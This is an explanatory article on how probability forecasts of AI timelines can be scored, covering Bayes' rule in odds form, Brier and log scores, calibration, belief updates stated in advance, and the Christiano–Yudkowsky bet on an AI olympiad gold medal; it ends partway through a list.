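# Bets and belief updates stated in advance as ways to score AI forecasts

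## How probability forecasts are scored

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of capability. It is usually stated as a probability for each date, such as 10% by 2030 and 50% by 2040. Forecasters choose different levels, but many use transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Other forecasts concern takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. Forecasters call a takeoff "hard" or "fast" if it is short and abrupt.

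Informed people disagree widely about AI timelines and takeoff, and few of their forecasts can be checked yet. To test sooner who is right, some forecasters state in advance how much a given result will change their beliefs, or they bet on the result. Both practices use simple arithmetic to compare probabilities with events, much of which statisticians and weather forecasters worked out in the twentieth century.

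### Probabilities, odds and evidence

Nobody can score the claim that something "might happen". *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) notes that the phrase can mean a probability as low as 10% or as high as 90%, depending on context. A probability forecast gives a number instead. It also needs a deadline and criteria clear enough for someone to rule afterwards on whether the event happened, a ruling called the forecast's resolution. If nobody fixed the criteria in advance, a forecaster whose forecast seems to have failed can claim that the event almost happened or that it will happen eventually, two defences the paper describes.

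Odds are another way of writing a probability. An event with probability p has odds of p/(1 − p), which is the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. A probability of 2/3 is odds of 2 to 1, and a probability of 50% is odds of 1 to 1.

The advantage of odds is that they make Bayes' rule, the theorem on how evidence should change a belief, a matter of one multiplication:

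posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds of a hypothesis before the evidence comes in, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. Orloff and Bloom (2022) give the example of a screening test in *Bayesian Updating*, their notes for a statistics course at MIT. Half a percent of people have the disease, so the prior odds for a random person are about 1 to 200. The test comes back positive for 99% of the sick and 2% of the healthy, so the likelihood ratio of a positive result is about 50. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives posterior odds of about 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. The patient is still probably healthy, even though the positive result is strong evidence of disease. Similarly,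 two people can agree on how strongly a result supports a hypothesis and still disagree about the hypothesis, because their prior odds were far apart.

Likelihood ratios multiply, so their logarithms add. A bit is the base-2 logarithm of a likelihood ratio, so a ratio of 2 is one bit. Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, an online tutorial, gives the example of a traveller at an airport waiting for either Andrew or Betty, with even odds on each. The car that arrives is blue, which is twice as likely if Andrew is driving, so this counts as one bit against Betty. The driver honks, which is four times as likely with Betty and adds two bits for her. The car is on time, which is twice as likely with Betty and adds one more. The total is two bits for Betty, which gives odds of 4 to 1, or a probability of 80%.

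Bits can be added in this way only if the pieces of evidence are independent given who the driver is. If Betty honked mainly when she was on time, the traveller would be counting part of the same evidence twice. How much a bit changes a probability depends on the starting point. One bit raises a belief from 50% to 67%, but a belief of 94% only to 97%.

### The Brier score and the logarithmic score

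Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed the best-known score for probability forecasts. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, took the squared distance between the forecast and what happened. For a yes/no event, let q be the forecast probability, and let X be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The Brier score is then

(q − X)²

A perfect forecast scores 0 and a fully confident wrong one scores 1, so lower is better. Brier himself added the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles every score, and some later writers put a minus sign in front so that higher is better.

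The logarithmic score, or log score, is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. A forecaster who gives an event probability q scores log q if it happens and log(1 − q) if it does not. Higher scores are better, and the maximum is zero, for a perfect forecast. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. All the scores on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, are versions of the log score, according to the LessWrong post *Scoring rules*.

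Take two forecasters, one at 70% and one at 50%, on the same event.

| Forecast | Brier score if it happens | Brier score if it does not | Log score if it happens | Log score if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | −0.51 bits | −1.74 bits |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | −1 bit | −1 bit |

If the event happens, a forecaster who gave it 70% gains log₂(0.7/0.5), or about 0.49 bits, on one who gave it 50%. If it does not happen, the first forecaster loses log₂(0.5/0.3), or about 0.74 bits, to the second. The loss is larger than the gain, but the first forecaster thinks it is less likely, and so expects to come out ahead by about 0.12 bits on average. The second forecaster, who thinks both outcomes are equally likely, expects to come out ahead by about 0.13 bits. Both should therefore be willing to have their forecasts compared, if they believe them.

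The difference between two forecasters' log scores is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between their forecasts, a point that Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, credit to the statistician I. J. Good in 1952. An onlooker can therefore treat the two forecasters as rival hypotheses and apply Bayes' rule. Suppose one forecaster gives an event 70% and the other 50%, and the onlooker starts at even odds on which of them has the better view. If the event happens, the odds move to 7 to 5 in favour of the forecaster at 70%, a probability of about 58%. If it does not, they move to 5 to 3 in favour of the forecaster at 50%, or about 63%. Both shifts are small, and one resolved question seldom produces a larger one unless the forecasts were far apart.

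MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, explains the Kelly rule, under which a bettor chooses the stake that maximises the expected logarithm of their bankroll. A bettor who gives an event a 70% chance and can bet on it at even odds should stake 40% of their bankroll. A win multiplies the bankroll by 1.4 and a loss multiplies it by 0.6. In base-2 logarithms, these are a gain of 0.49 and a loss of 0.74, the same as the differences in the log scores above. The log score can therefore be read as the record of a gambler who bets strictly according to their beliefs, against someone else's odds.

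### Why honest reporting does best

Brier wanted a score that gave forecasters no reason to predict anything other than what they expected. He worried that, under a badly chosen score, forecasters who knew how their supervisors would mark them might find it easier to study the scoring method than the weather, and might change their forecasts to score better.

Statisticians now call such a score a proper scoring rule: forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If any other report does strictly worse, the rule is strictly proper. The Brier score passes the test in one line. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is p and reports q. The expected score is

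p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The forecaster cannot change the term p(1 − p). The term (q − p)² is the penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when q equals p. For the log score, the expected value is p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q). Its slope with respect to q is proportional to p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is positive when q is below p, zero when q equals p, and negative when q is above p. The forecaster therefore again gets the best expected score only by honestly reporting p.

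Scoring forecasters by the probability they gave to whatever happened, without taking the logarithm, rewards them for overstating their confidence. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance and reports q expects a score of 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q), or 0.3 + 0.4q. This rises with q, so they maximize their expected score by reporting 100%.

Gneiting and Raftery show the effect of this kind of mistake on real data. They took 16,015 records of sea-level pressure in the Pacific Northwest, each with forecasts from five runs of a weather model. The five runs agreed too closely, so the typical error of their average was about 1.55 times what their spread implied. Gneiting and Raftery then multiplied the width of the forecast range by different factors to find the one with the best average score. Under four proper scores, the best factor was between 1.6 and 2.4, which widens the range. Under two improper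 scores, one of them the continuous version of the score without the logarithm, the best factors were 0.05 and 0.02, which would have made an already overconfident model's forecasts nearly certain.

A proper score can also fail to encourage honest forecasts when there is a prize. MacKay's department at York runs prediction contests for football tournaments, and he won the 2010 World Cup round under the Brier score. He was leading with a few games left, so he replaced the probabilities he had calculated with more cautious ones to protect his position. Players just behind the leader have an incentive to exaggerate and hope for luck. MacKay's remedy for his contests was to collect every forecast before the first match. A proper score encourages honesty only if what the forecaster cares about rises in proportion to the score. Most AI forecasters want public reputation, which may not rise that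 way.

The Brier and log scores differ most when forecasts are close to 0% or 100%. Suppose an event happens that one forecaster put at 1% and another at 0.1%. Their Brier scores are nearly equal, at 0.98 and 0.998. Their log scores are −6.6 and −10 bits, so the second forecaster is more than three bits behind. A forecaster who said 0% has a log score of minus infinity, and no later success can raise their total. MacKay compares this to a gambler who stakes everything on the wrong outcome and can no longer play. Gneiting and Raftery are warier of the log score because a few extreme cases can dominate its average. AI forecasters often put small probabilities on large events, so the choice of score can change which forecaster ranks higher.

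### Calibration

Forecasters are well calibrated if events happen about as often as their probabilities imply. For example, about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance should happen. Brier checked 85 rain forecasts this way and found that it rained only half the time when the forecast probability was between 80% and 100%. He concluded that the forecaster should adjust the probability scale.

Useful forecasts need more than good calibration. In another of Brier's examples, it rained on 3 days out of 10. A forecaster who could not tell one day from another but gave 30% every day would have been perfectly calibrated and scored 0.42 on Brier's doubled scale. The actual forecasts, which gave high probabilities on some days and low ones on others, scored 0.19. The ability to tell cases apart improves both Brier and log scores, but a calibration check alone does not measure it.

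Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts. A single forecast of 70% cannot be well or badly calibrated, because the event either happens or does not, and nobody can observe the true probability. Average scores can be compared between people only if they answered the same questions. A forecaster in a desert will have better rain scores than an equally skilled one on a wet coast, and someone who forecasts only easy AI questions has the same advantage over someone who takes the hard ones.

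### Why AI timelines are hard to score

Most methods for scoring probability forecasts were developed for rain forecasts, where the outcome is known the next day and there is then a new forecast to score. Forecasts of AI timelines lack nearly all the features that make rain forecasts easy to score.

The forecasts resolve far in the future, and the years before then provide little information. Suppose an optimist about AI progress gives a 20% chance that transformative AI arrives by the end of 2030, and a sceptic gives 5%. If it arrives, the optimist scores two bits more than the sceptic. If it does not, the sceptic scores log₂(0.95/0.80), or about a quarter of a bit, more than the optimist. The sceptic could therefore be right year after year and gain only a small lead.

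The event also happens at most once, so nobody can build up a calibration record on it. A forecaster who gives probabilities for 2030, 2035 and 2040 has made three forecasts, but all three depend on the same view of AI progress, so they will tend to be right or wrong together.

Unclear definitions also make forecasts hard to score. People mean different things by "human-level" or "transformative", and they may still disagree about whether AI has reached that point after it has done so. A more precise measure, such as the share of remote jobs that AI systems could take over, is easier to judge. But forecasters still have to predict how that measure relates to the change people care about, and they can disagree about that instead.

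Finally, a person who correctly forecasts that AI will kill everyone can't collect money or credit, because nobody would be left to settle the bet or score the forecast. This problem especially affects takeoff forecasts, which resolve only after AI has reached roughly human level. If takeoff is fast, there may be very little time between the evidence and the event.

Stated updates and bets both get around these obstacles by testing forecasters on a nearer, better-defined event. In a stated update, a forecaster declares, before anyone knows the outcome, what they will believe after each possible outcome. In a bet, two people who disagree set terms and criteria, and the loser loses money or reputation. Tetlock and colleagues recommended both for disputes in psychology. They suggested that defenders and critics of the idea of general cognitive ability could have agreed, before seeing data from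 a forecasting tournament, to adjust their confidence according to how well an intelligence test predicted forecasters' accuracy. They also urged rival camps to place "reputational bets" on experiments. In AI, the best-known case is the bet between the researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who disagree about takeoff, on AI performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Such a test only works if the two sides give the nearer event different probabilities. If they give it the same probability, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the result provides zero bits of evidence for either side, however surprising it is.

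## Stating in advance how a result will change a belief

A stated update links a large claim, H, to a nearer event, E. Suppose H is that transformative AI will arrive by 2040, and E is that an AI system passes a certain hard test by the end of next year. A complete statement has four numbers:

- P(H), the forecaster's present belief in the claim
- P(E), the probability they give to the event
- P(H|E), the probability of H given E, which is the belief they will hold if the event happens
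- P(H|not E), the belief they will hold if it does not

Christiano stated in advance how a result at the mathematical olympiad would change his beliefs. Many forecasters give only one or two of the numbers in such a statement, which makes mistakes hard to see.

### Three numbers fix the fourth

H can come true along with E or without it, so the two cases must add up to the forecaster's total belief in H:

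P(H) = P(E) × P(H|E) + P(not E) × P(H|not E)

The present belief is therefore the average of the two later beliefs, weighted by how likely each outcome is. Suppose a forecaster gives H 40% and E 30%, and would raise H to 55% if E happened. That outcome contributes 0.30 × 0.55, or 0.165, of the 0.40. The other 0.235 must come from the 70% chance that E does not happen, so in that case the forecaster must lower H to 0.235/0.70, or 33.6%.

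| Outcome | Probability | Belief in H afterwards | Change | Probability × change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E happens | 30% | 55% | +15 points | +4.5 |
| E does not happen | 70% | 33.6% | −6.4 points | −4.5 |

These numbers also show how strong the forecaster thinks the evidence is. Going from 40% to 55% moves the odds on H from 0.67 to 1.22, so E has a likelihood ratio of about 1.8, or 0.87 bits in favour of H. If E does not happen, the ratio is about 0.76, or 0.40 bits against H.

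The less likely outcome always moves the belief further. Here the odds against E are 7 to 3, so the upward move is 7/3 times the downward one. Someone who was 95% sure that an AI system would pass the test can learn little when it does. If they gave H a 40% probability beforehand, they can rise to 42% at most, however impressive the system looks.

It also follows that nobody can coherently plan to become more confident whatever happens. If E would raise the belief, then E not happening must lower it. A forecaster who says "if AI passes the test I'll go from 40% to 55%, and if it fails I'll stay at 40%" is treating the AI as certain to fail, because the equation then holds only if P(E) is zero.

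Leaving out P(E) can hide a less obvious mistake. Suppose another forecaster is at 40% and promises to go to 55% if E happens and 38% if it does not. The mistake is easy to miss because 40% lies between the two later beliefs, but the three numbers imply a P(E) of about 12%. If the forecaster actually thinks E is 30% likely, the average of their later beliefs is 43.1% instead of 40%, and at least one of the four numbers has to change.

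A bookmaker could make a certain profit from this second forecaster. The bookmaker buys a ticket from the forecaster for $40 that pays $100 if H is true, and sells them a ticket for $5.10 that pays $17 if E happens. The forecaster considers both prices fair. Once E has resolved, the bookmaker sells the first ticket back at the forecaster's new price, which is $55 if E happened and $38 if it didn't. The forecaster loses $3.10 either way. Philosophers call such a scheme, with bets made at different times, a diachronic Dutch book.

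### Present belief and expected future belief

Yudkowsky's essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* proposed the name in its title for the rule that the expected belief after seeing the evidence must equal the belief before it. Philosophers discuss a closely related rule as the reflection principle, which Maher (1992) credits to Michael Goldstein in 1983 and Bas van Fraassen in 1984. Schwarz, in *Desire Reflection*, writes it as

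P₁(A | P₂(A) = x) = x

On the supposition that they will later believe a claim A to degree x, a person should believe A to degree x now. Averaging over all possible values of x gives the version Briggs uses in *Distorted Reflection*, in which a person's current belief should equal their expected future belief.

Briggs notes that philosophers have defended the principle with diachronic Dutch books. The blog post *Williams on Accuracy, Reflection, and Conditionalization* (2013) discusses an argument that doesn't use bets. Suppose a forecaster at 40% knows that next year they will be at either 45% or 55%. Moving to 45% now would bring them closer to both possible future beliefs, so it makes no sense to stay at 40%. If distance is squared error, as in the Brier score, or another measure of the same family, this reasoning leads to the full rule about averages.

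The reflection principle has exceptions, because people do not always expect their later beliefs to be reasonable. In Maher's example, a person knows that they cannot drive safely after ten drinks, but also that after ten drinks they would be sure they could. That expected confidence is no reason to be confident now. Van Fraassen (1995), replying to critics, recounts their use of cases like that of Ulysses, who foresaw that the sirens' song would derange him. Memory loss is another exception. A researcher who reads a decisive result today should not weaken their belief now because they expect to have forgotten the result in ten years.

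In these cases, P(H|E) no longer predicts what the person will later think. The equation with the four numbers is still true, because it is a theorem about probabilities that a person holds at one time. An AI forecaster may foresee that a public defeat will make them stubborn, or that an impressive demonstration will sway them too much. The number to write down is the probability of H that they now consider the right response to E. If they expect to respond differently, they can say so separately.

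### Updates in a predictable direction

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith applied this arithmetic to worries about AI in a 2023 essay. He argued that, contrary to a common misreading, people who reason well can sometimes predict which way their beliefs will move. Someone who is 99% sure who won an election should be 99% sure that opening the newspaper will make them more confident. The 1% chance of falling 99 points to 0% balances the 99% chance of rising one point to 100%.

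His main example concerned GPT-6, which did not yet exist. Suppose a person thinks there is an 80% chance that the model will be "scary smart". If it is, they would put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50%, and if not, at 10%. Their current estimate should then be 42%. They have an 80% chance of becoming more worried, but only by 8 points, and a 20% chance of becoming less worried, by 32 points.

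A person may even expect their belief to move away from what they think is true. In an example Carlsmith credits to the researcher Katja Grace, a passenger is in a boat on a river with an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead. One waterfall in ten would be fatal, so the passenger's chance of dying is 8%. If there is no waterfall, the passenger will see a sign saying so a mile downstream. They will probably see no sign and raise their estimated chance of dying to 10%, even though they still expect to survive. Similarly, someone who expects advanced AI to arrive and probably go well can expect to grow more worried as it approaches.

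Forecasters disagree about how strongly a steady drift in a forecast suggests poor updating. The Effective Altruism Forum post *What's BLUF?* argues that if someone starts at 60% on an event that will in fact happen, the evidence will on average move them towards 100%. It cites Yudkowsky for the contrary view, that such drifts are a sign of poor updating. The post's claim is compatible with conservation of expected evidence, because it averages only over cases where the event happens. *Geometric Intuition for a Surprising Result*, a post on the statistics blog Bayesian Spectacles, gives an example with two rival models at 50% each. The first model's expected probability after the data is 60% if it is true and 40% if the second model is true, so the overall average is still 50%. The forecaster does not know which model is true, so they cannot raise the first model's probability in advance.

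Carlsmith's rule is that nobody should see more than a 1 in x chance of their belief in a claim growing x-fold. This follows because P(E) × P(H|E) cannot exceed P(H), where H is the claim and E is the new evidence. For example, a sceptic who thinks there is a 10% chance that a paper in *Nature* will raise their estimate of catastrophe to 1% must already be at 0.1% or more.

Carlsmith found that he had broken the rule himself. He had published a 5% estimate of catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% probability that the relevant kind of advanced AI would exist by then. If there is almost no risk without such AI, the two figures imply a risk of only about 8% with it. When he imagined facing such systems, he realized that he expected to be far more worried than that. He soon more than doubled his estimate, though he could not clearly point to anything that had happened in the meantime as the reason.

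### What the forecaster can no longer claim

People who don't state in advance how a result will change their belief can fit almost any outcome to what they already thought. Yudkowsky's essay takes an extreme example from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of women accused of witchcraft. If an accused woman fled, her accusers took this as proof of guilt. If she stayed, they said the devil had held her back. Each inference might have persuaded someone who heard of only one case, but Spee saw both. When people state beforehand how each possible outcome would change their belief, anyone can check that opposite outcomes would not both strengthen it.

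*No Support Beyond Reach* (Chis-Ciure, 2026) describes a "one-way evidential ratchet" in experiments that compare theories of consciousness. Supporters count a successful prediction in favour of the whole theory, but blame a failed one on an auxiliary assumption, such as the choice of measuring instrument or brain region. The paper proposes that a success should support a theory only as deeply as the matching failure would have damaged it.

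If a result is more probable under one theory than under its rival, the opposite result must be less probable under that theory than under the rival, because the two probabilities add up to 1 under each theory. A result can therefore support a theory only if the opposite result would have counted against it. So a forecaster who would blame a missed AI milestone on one laboratory's priorities cannot count reaching the milestone as support for their general theory of AI progress.

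Sometimes the auxiliary assumption was wrong. The forecaster may then correct it, but this does not improve the original forecast. *Evidence and Elimination* (2025) explains in Bayesian terms that a theory loses credibility if it fits the data only under finely tuned assumptions. Suppose a view of AI progress is compatible with ten equally likely assumptions about funding, and only one of them leads to the observed result. The view gave that result a probability of 10%, and picking the right assumption afterwards does not raise that probability.

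### Preregistration and Bayesian adversarial collaboration

Scientists do something similar when they preregister a study, publishing their predictions and planned analysis before they collect the data. This guards against hindsight, but a pass or fail criterion does not specify how much anyone should change their mind. In 2023 the Cogitate Consortium presented the results of a preregistered test of two theories of consciousness, global neuronal workspace theory and integrated information theory. *Methodological issues in consciousness research* (Kirkeby-Hinrup, Stephens and colleagues, 2025) reports that the presenters quoted the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's remark that "no one changes their mind", and adds that nobody knows what evidence would change a given researcher's mind. A researcher who states an update in advance provides that information, at least for one piece of evidence.

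The Cogitate test was an adversarial collaboration, a study that rival researchers design together. In *Accelerating Scientific Progress Through Bayesian Adversarial Collaboration*, Corcoran, Hohwy and Friston (2023) argue that too much concern with refuting theories outright has held such studies back. They propose treating each study as evidence that shifts belief between theories by some amount. Researchers could then add up the results of many studies that are informative but not decisive, which is close to how forecasters use bits.

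The INTREPID consortium plans to apply the method to three theories: integrated information theory, active inference and neurorepresentationalism. *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* (Abbatecola, ’t Hart and colleagues, 2026) describes one group of its experiments. Participants judge distances, areas and curved motion near the blind spot, the gap in each eye's field of view that people normally don't notice. Integrated information theory predicts that space there will seem smaller. Active inference predicts no such distortion, only less precise judgements. Neurorepresentationalism predicts either no distortion or a modest one. The researchers will turn each theory's registered predictions into a statistical model and calculate how probable the observed data are under each. The ratio of these probabilities for any two theories is the likelihood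 ratio between them.

Anyone can recompute INTREPID's likelihood ratio from the data and the models, so in this respect its method is stronger than a stated update, where the ratio depends on the forecaster's judgement. But it compares theories and does not commit any theorist to a new belief. The theorists also gave their confidence in each prediction only as low, medium or high, and these labels can mislead. Neurorepresentationalism's prediction about distortion has high confidence and the other two have medium, but it covers two of the possible results, so it is easier to get right. Abbatecola and colleagues acknowledge that the theories predicted the direction of the effects but not their size. A model needs a size, so the final ratio will depend partly on how the researchers choose one.

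Adversarial collaboration is also slow. INTREPID's workshops took place in 2020, and the researchers were still collecting data when they wrote the protocol. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) surveyed and interviewed 29 scholars from 13 such projects. The scholars reported more work at the start than in ordinary collaborations. By contrast, a forecaster can write down four numbers in an afternoon, without an opponent's agreement.

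### Results that the question did not distinguish

The main weakness of a stated update is that the forecaster commits to a response based only on whether E happens, when the right response can also depend on how it happens. P(H|E) is an average over all the ways E could happen. In the first example, the forecaster might go to 70% if a general-purpose AI system passes the test and to 40% if a system built specially for the test passes. If the two cases are equally likely, they average to the stated 55%. But if a specialised system does pass, the forecaster should stay at 40%, where they started, even though E happened and they had promised to go to 55%.

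An onlooker can't tell this from an excuse. The forecaster can prevent the dispute only by stating the two cases separately beforehand, with a probability for each. The coherence rule still applies, but the average now covers three outcomes instead of two. Chis-Ciure recommends using categories that cover every possible result in this way, including a residual category for failed measurements and anything else that fits nowhere. Each extra category makes later reinterpretation harder, but it requires another probability that the forecaster may have little basis for. A residual category helps only if the forecaster also says what they will believe if the result falls into it.

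Other news may arrive before E resolves. Suppose that by then the forecaster has risen from 40% to 60% on H for unrelated reasons. Moving to 55% when E happens would now lower their belief in response to favourable evidence. It is better to apply the same likelihood ratio of 1.8 to the new odds, which gives about 73%. As with any sum of bits, the two pieces of evidence must be independent. For example, E should move the forecaster less after a leaked report that an AI system was close to passing the test.

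Forecasters may also decide that their original numbers were bad. Carlsmith warns against holding a new estimate down to stay consistent with an old one, and recommends admitting the mistake. INTREPID allows changes to its protocol if the research teams and the three theory leaders agree, and it records each change with a date. A forecaster can likewise revise a statement and date the change before the outcome is known. After that, they can still believe whatever the evidence supports, but they should be judged by the original statement.

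## The Christiano–Yudkowsky bet on the mathematical olympiad

In February 2022 Paul Christiano published the terms of a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky on whether an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students, by 2025. He gave both men's probabilities and stated how a gold medal would change his beliefs about AI timelines and takeoff. In July 2025 two companies announced systems that had reached gold-medal level, and Christiano confirmed that the event had happened.

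### From a debate about takeoff to a bet

On 14 September 2021 Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote a live commentary on Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* and then debated it with him. They later published the transcript. Christiano expected fairly continuous progress, with AI changing the economy a great deal before anyone built a superintelligent system. Yudkowsky thought progress could jump, perhaps before AI had changed the economy much.

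In a later conversation with Christiano, Yudkowsky called one new result an "iota" of evidence for Christiano's side. Two weeks later he said that another result, from a program called EfficientZero that learned to play Atari video games, falsified Christiano's view of current AI if it was true. He made both judgements after seeing the results.

The argument continued in online comments that November. Yudkowsky made a remark that Christiano took to imply he had been surprised by AlphaGo, a program that plays Go, and by the language model GPT-3. Christiano replied that neither had surprised him, and that it was hard to say whom they had surprised unless people made predictions in advance. He wanted forecasts on record so that in five years the two men would not both be claiming that events supported them. Yudkowsky agreed with the principle but pointed out that Christiano had not publicly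 predicted GPT-3 either.

Yudkowsky suspected that he was more optimistic than Christiano about theorem proving, the use of computers to prove mathematical statements. He asked Christiano what he thought theorem provers could not do within five years. Christiano named the IMO Grand Challenge, a call for an AI that could win an olympiad gold medal, and said it was significantly more than five years away.

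Christiano first gave a probability of about 1% for success in 2024. He soon raised this to 2%, and gave less than 4% for success by the end of 2025. When another reader pointed out that the Metaculus forecast for success by 2025 was about 8%, Yudkowsky said his own probability was at least 16%. He later said he had looked at the Metaculus forecast and doubled it.

Christiano had competed in the olympiad in 2008 and was relying on memory, so he went back to the problems. Contestants get six problems, worth seven points each, over two days, with four and a half hours a day. About 8% of contestants win gold, according to *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Four complete solutions were enough for gold in three of the ten years before 2025, and the other years required five.

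Christiano found that he had underestimated how often solving four problems would be enough for gold. He looked at ten past olympiads and imagined a very impressive theorem prover attempting each one. He thought gold was plausible in two, possible but tough in four, and unlikely in the other four. He doubled his probability that an AI would win gold to 8%, and kept his probability that one would solve the hardest problem at 4%.

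### The terms

Christiano wrote down these predictions in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, shortly after OpenAI announced a theorem prover that had solved two olympiad problems. The predictions covered the 2022 to 2025 olympiads, and the AI had to exist before the olympiad it attempted.

| Event | Christiano | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| An AI wins gold | under 8% | over 16% |
| An AI solves the hardest problem | under 4% | no figure |

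The terms mentioned no money. Christiano invited Yudkowsky to state a figure above 16%, which would earn him more credit if he was right and lose him more if he was wrong. After emailing Yudkowsky, Christiano treated the prediction as exactly 16%.

The second prediction was closer to Christiano's belief that the hardest olympiad problems are very hard for machines. Human contestants who can solve such problems are usually the ones who win gold. A machine might instead win gold by collecting points on routine problems in a lucky year, and there were four years in which this could happen.

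His rule made problem 6, the last of the second day, the "hardest" problem by default. Problem 3, the last of the first day, replaced it if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 3 was combinatorics (roughly, the mathematics of counting and arrangement) and problem 6 was algebra. The rule was meant to exclude problems that look hard to people but that a program can work through mechanically.

Readers disagreed about whether an AI was more likely to solve the "hardest" problem or to win gold. One thought the hardest problem was more likely, and pointed out that a suitable program could prove problem 3 of 2005, an inequality, in a single line. Another, a former olympiad silver medallist, thought gold was much more likely. Christiano conceded to the first reader that there might easily be a 10% chance of such an inequality being the hardest problem in one of the four years, and a 50% chance that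 a serious effort would solve it. Given a serious effort, those figures imply a 5% chance of success from inequalities alone, which is more than his stated 4%.

### What gold would do to Christiano's beliefs

Christiano said an AI gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. He considered it direct evidence that powerful AI was coming sooner, or was at least technically possible sooner. He would also raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%, because gold would suggest that engineering effort and social factors limit progress more than the steady scaling of machine learning does.

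He didn't say what he would believe if no AI won gold, but it can be calculated from his other numbers. He gave gold an 8% chance, so that outcome contributes 0.08 × 0.40, or 0.032, to his 0.25 probability of transformative AI by 2040. The remaining 0.218 comes from the 92% chance of no gold, so his probability in that case is 0.218/0.92, or about 23.7%. For hard takeoff, the same calculation gives (0.30 − 0.04)/0.92, or about 28.3%.

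| Claim | Before | After gold | After no gold | Likelihood ratio of gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI by 2040 | 25% | 40% | 23.7% | 2 |
| Hard takeoff | 30% | 50% | 28.3% | 2.3 |

Raising the probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40% moves the odds from 1/3 to 2/3, a factor of 2. Raising the probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50% moves the odds from 3/7 to 1, a factor of about 2.3. Christiano's numbers imply that he gave gold a 12.8% chance if transformative AI would arrive by 2040 and 6.4% if it would not, and a 13.3% chance if there would be a hard takeoff and 5.7% if there would not. He thought gold was unlikely in every case, so four years without one would have lowered each probability by less than two percentage points.

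Christiano said he would update in the same direction but somewhat less if an AI won gold in only some of the years and couldn't solve the hardest problems. If it won only silver or bronze, which he put at perhaps 20%, he would make none of these updates. Taken literally, this leaves his beliefs at 25% and 30% after a silver or bronze, so they have to fall a little further, to about 23.3% and 27.8%, if no AI wins any medal.

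Christiano had never worked on theorem proving, and he said his prediction was mostly an intuition about the field, with almost no trend to extrapolate. Few people had invested in theorem proving, so he said a jump there would be little evidence about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, which was much of what he and Yudkowsky disagreed about. A gold medal would, however, be some evidence for Yudkowsky's view that the future is hard to predict, and that Christiano's error bars were too narrow.

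### One bit of epistemic credit

Besides stating his own updates, Christiano said how the result should change the two men's standing as forecasters. He used "epistemic credit" to mean the weight one forecaster gains over another when an outcome favours their probability. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain log₂(0.16/0.08), or one bit. If none did, Christiano would gain log₂(0.92/0.84), or about an eighth of a bit.

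Each man expected to gain only slightly under his own forecast, about 0.04 bits on average for Christiano and 0.05 for Yudkowsky. Christiano wrote that such updates are "slow going" and wished for a bigger portfolio of bets, since it takes many bets of this size to show which of two forecasters is more accurate.

The original post converted the bits into weights. An onlooker who had given the two men equal weight should give Yudkowsky twice Christiano's weight after gold, and Christiano 1.1 times Yudkowsky's otherwise. This is a mixture of experts, in which the onlooker forecasts with a weighted average of the experts' probabilities and, after each result, multiplies each expert's weight by the probability that expert gave to that result. Here the average starts at 12%. The ratio of Yudkowsky's weight to Christiano's becomes 16 to 8 after gold and 84 to 92 after no gold.

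The two men would get the same weights if they bet their credit against each other under the Kelly rule. Suppose each starts with 1,000 units. Because their bankrolls are equal, they trade at the average of their probabilities, which is 12 units for a ticket that pays 100 if an AI wins gold. Christiano stakes 333 units, a third of his bankroll, and Yudkowsky stakes 45. If an AI wins gold, Yudkowsky has 1,333 units and Christiano 667, a ratio of 2 to 1. If none does, Christiano has 1,045 and Yudkowsky 955, or about 1.1 to 1. A reader who worked through a similar example used odds of 9 to 1, which are slightly too long, and got 1.08.

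Another reader objected that a weight of 2 was far too strong, mainly because neither man had spent much effort on the question. This reader would have chosen about 1.05 (about a fourteenth of a bit) after gold and 1.005 after no gold. They also wanted the weight to depend on details such as the year, since gold in 2022 would have been more impressive than gold in 2025.

Christiano replied that his numbers were right for an actual mixture of experts, but gave several reasons to update less, including that other evidence about the two men was not independent of this bet. He also said the bet compared a few hours of his own thinking with a few hours of Yudkowsky's, while onlookers want to know whose model of AI is right. He agreed that the weights were unreasonable as a prescription and moved them to a footnote.

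The single bit is a correct score for the two probabilities, and Christiano never withdrew it. How much it counts in the larger dispute depends on how closely each man's probability followed from his view of takeoff. For Christiano the connection was loose, since his probability had doubled in a week because he looked at old exam papers, with no change in his view of AI.

### Why they found no second bet

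The two men tried to find more questions. Christiano especially wanted a claim that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, so that Yudkowsky could also turn out badly wrong. They found no clean disagreement that would resolve, in Christiano's words, "before the end of days".

Yudkowsky was unhappy about how they had arrived at the olympiad question. He stressed that he had first named several things that seemed likelier on Christiano's view of the world than on his own:

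- fairly ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year
- the world economy doubling within some four-year period before the world ends
- $10 trillion spent on training a single AI model

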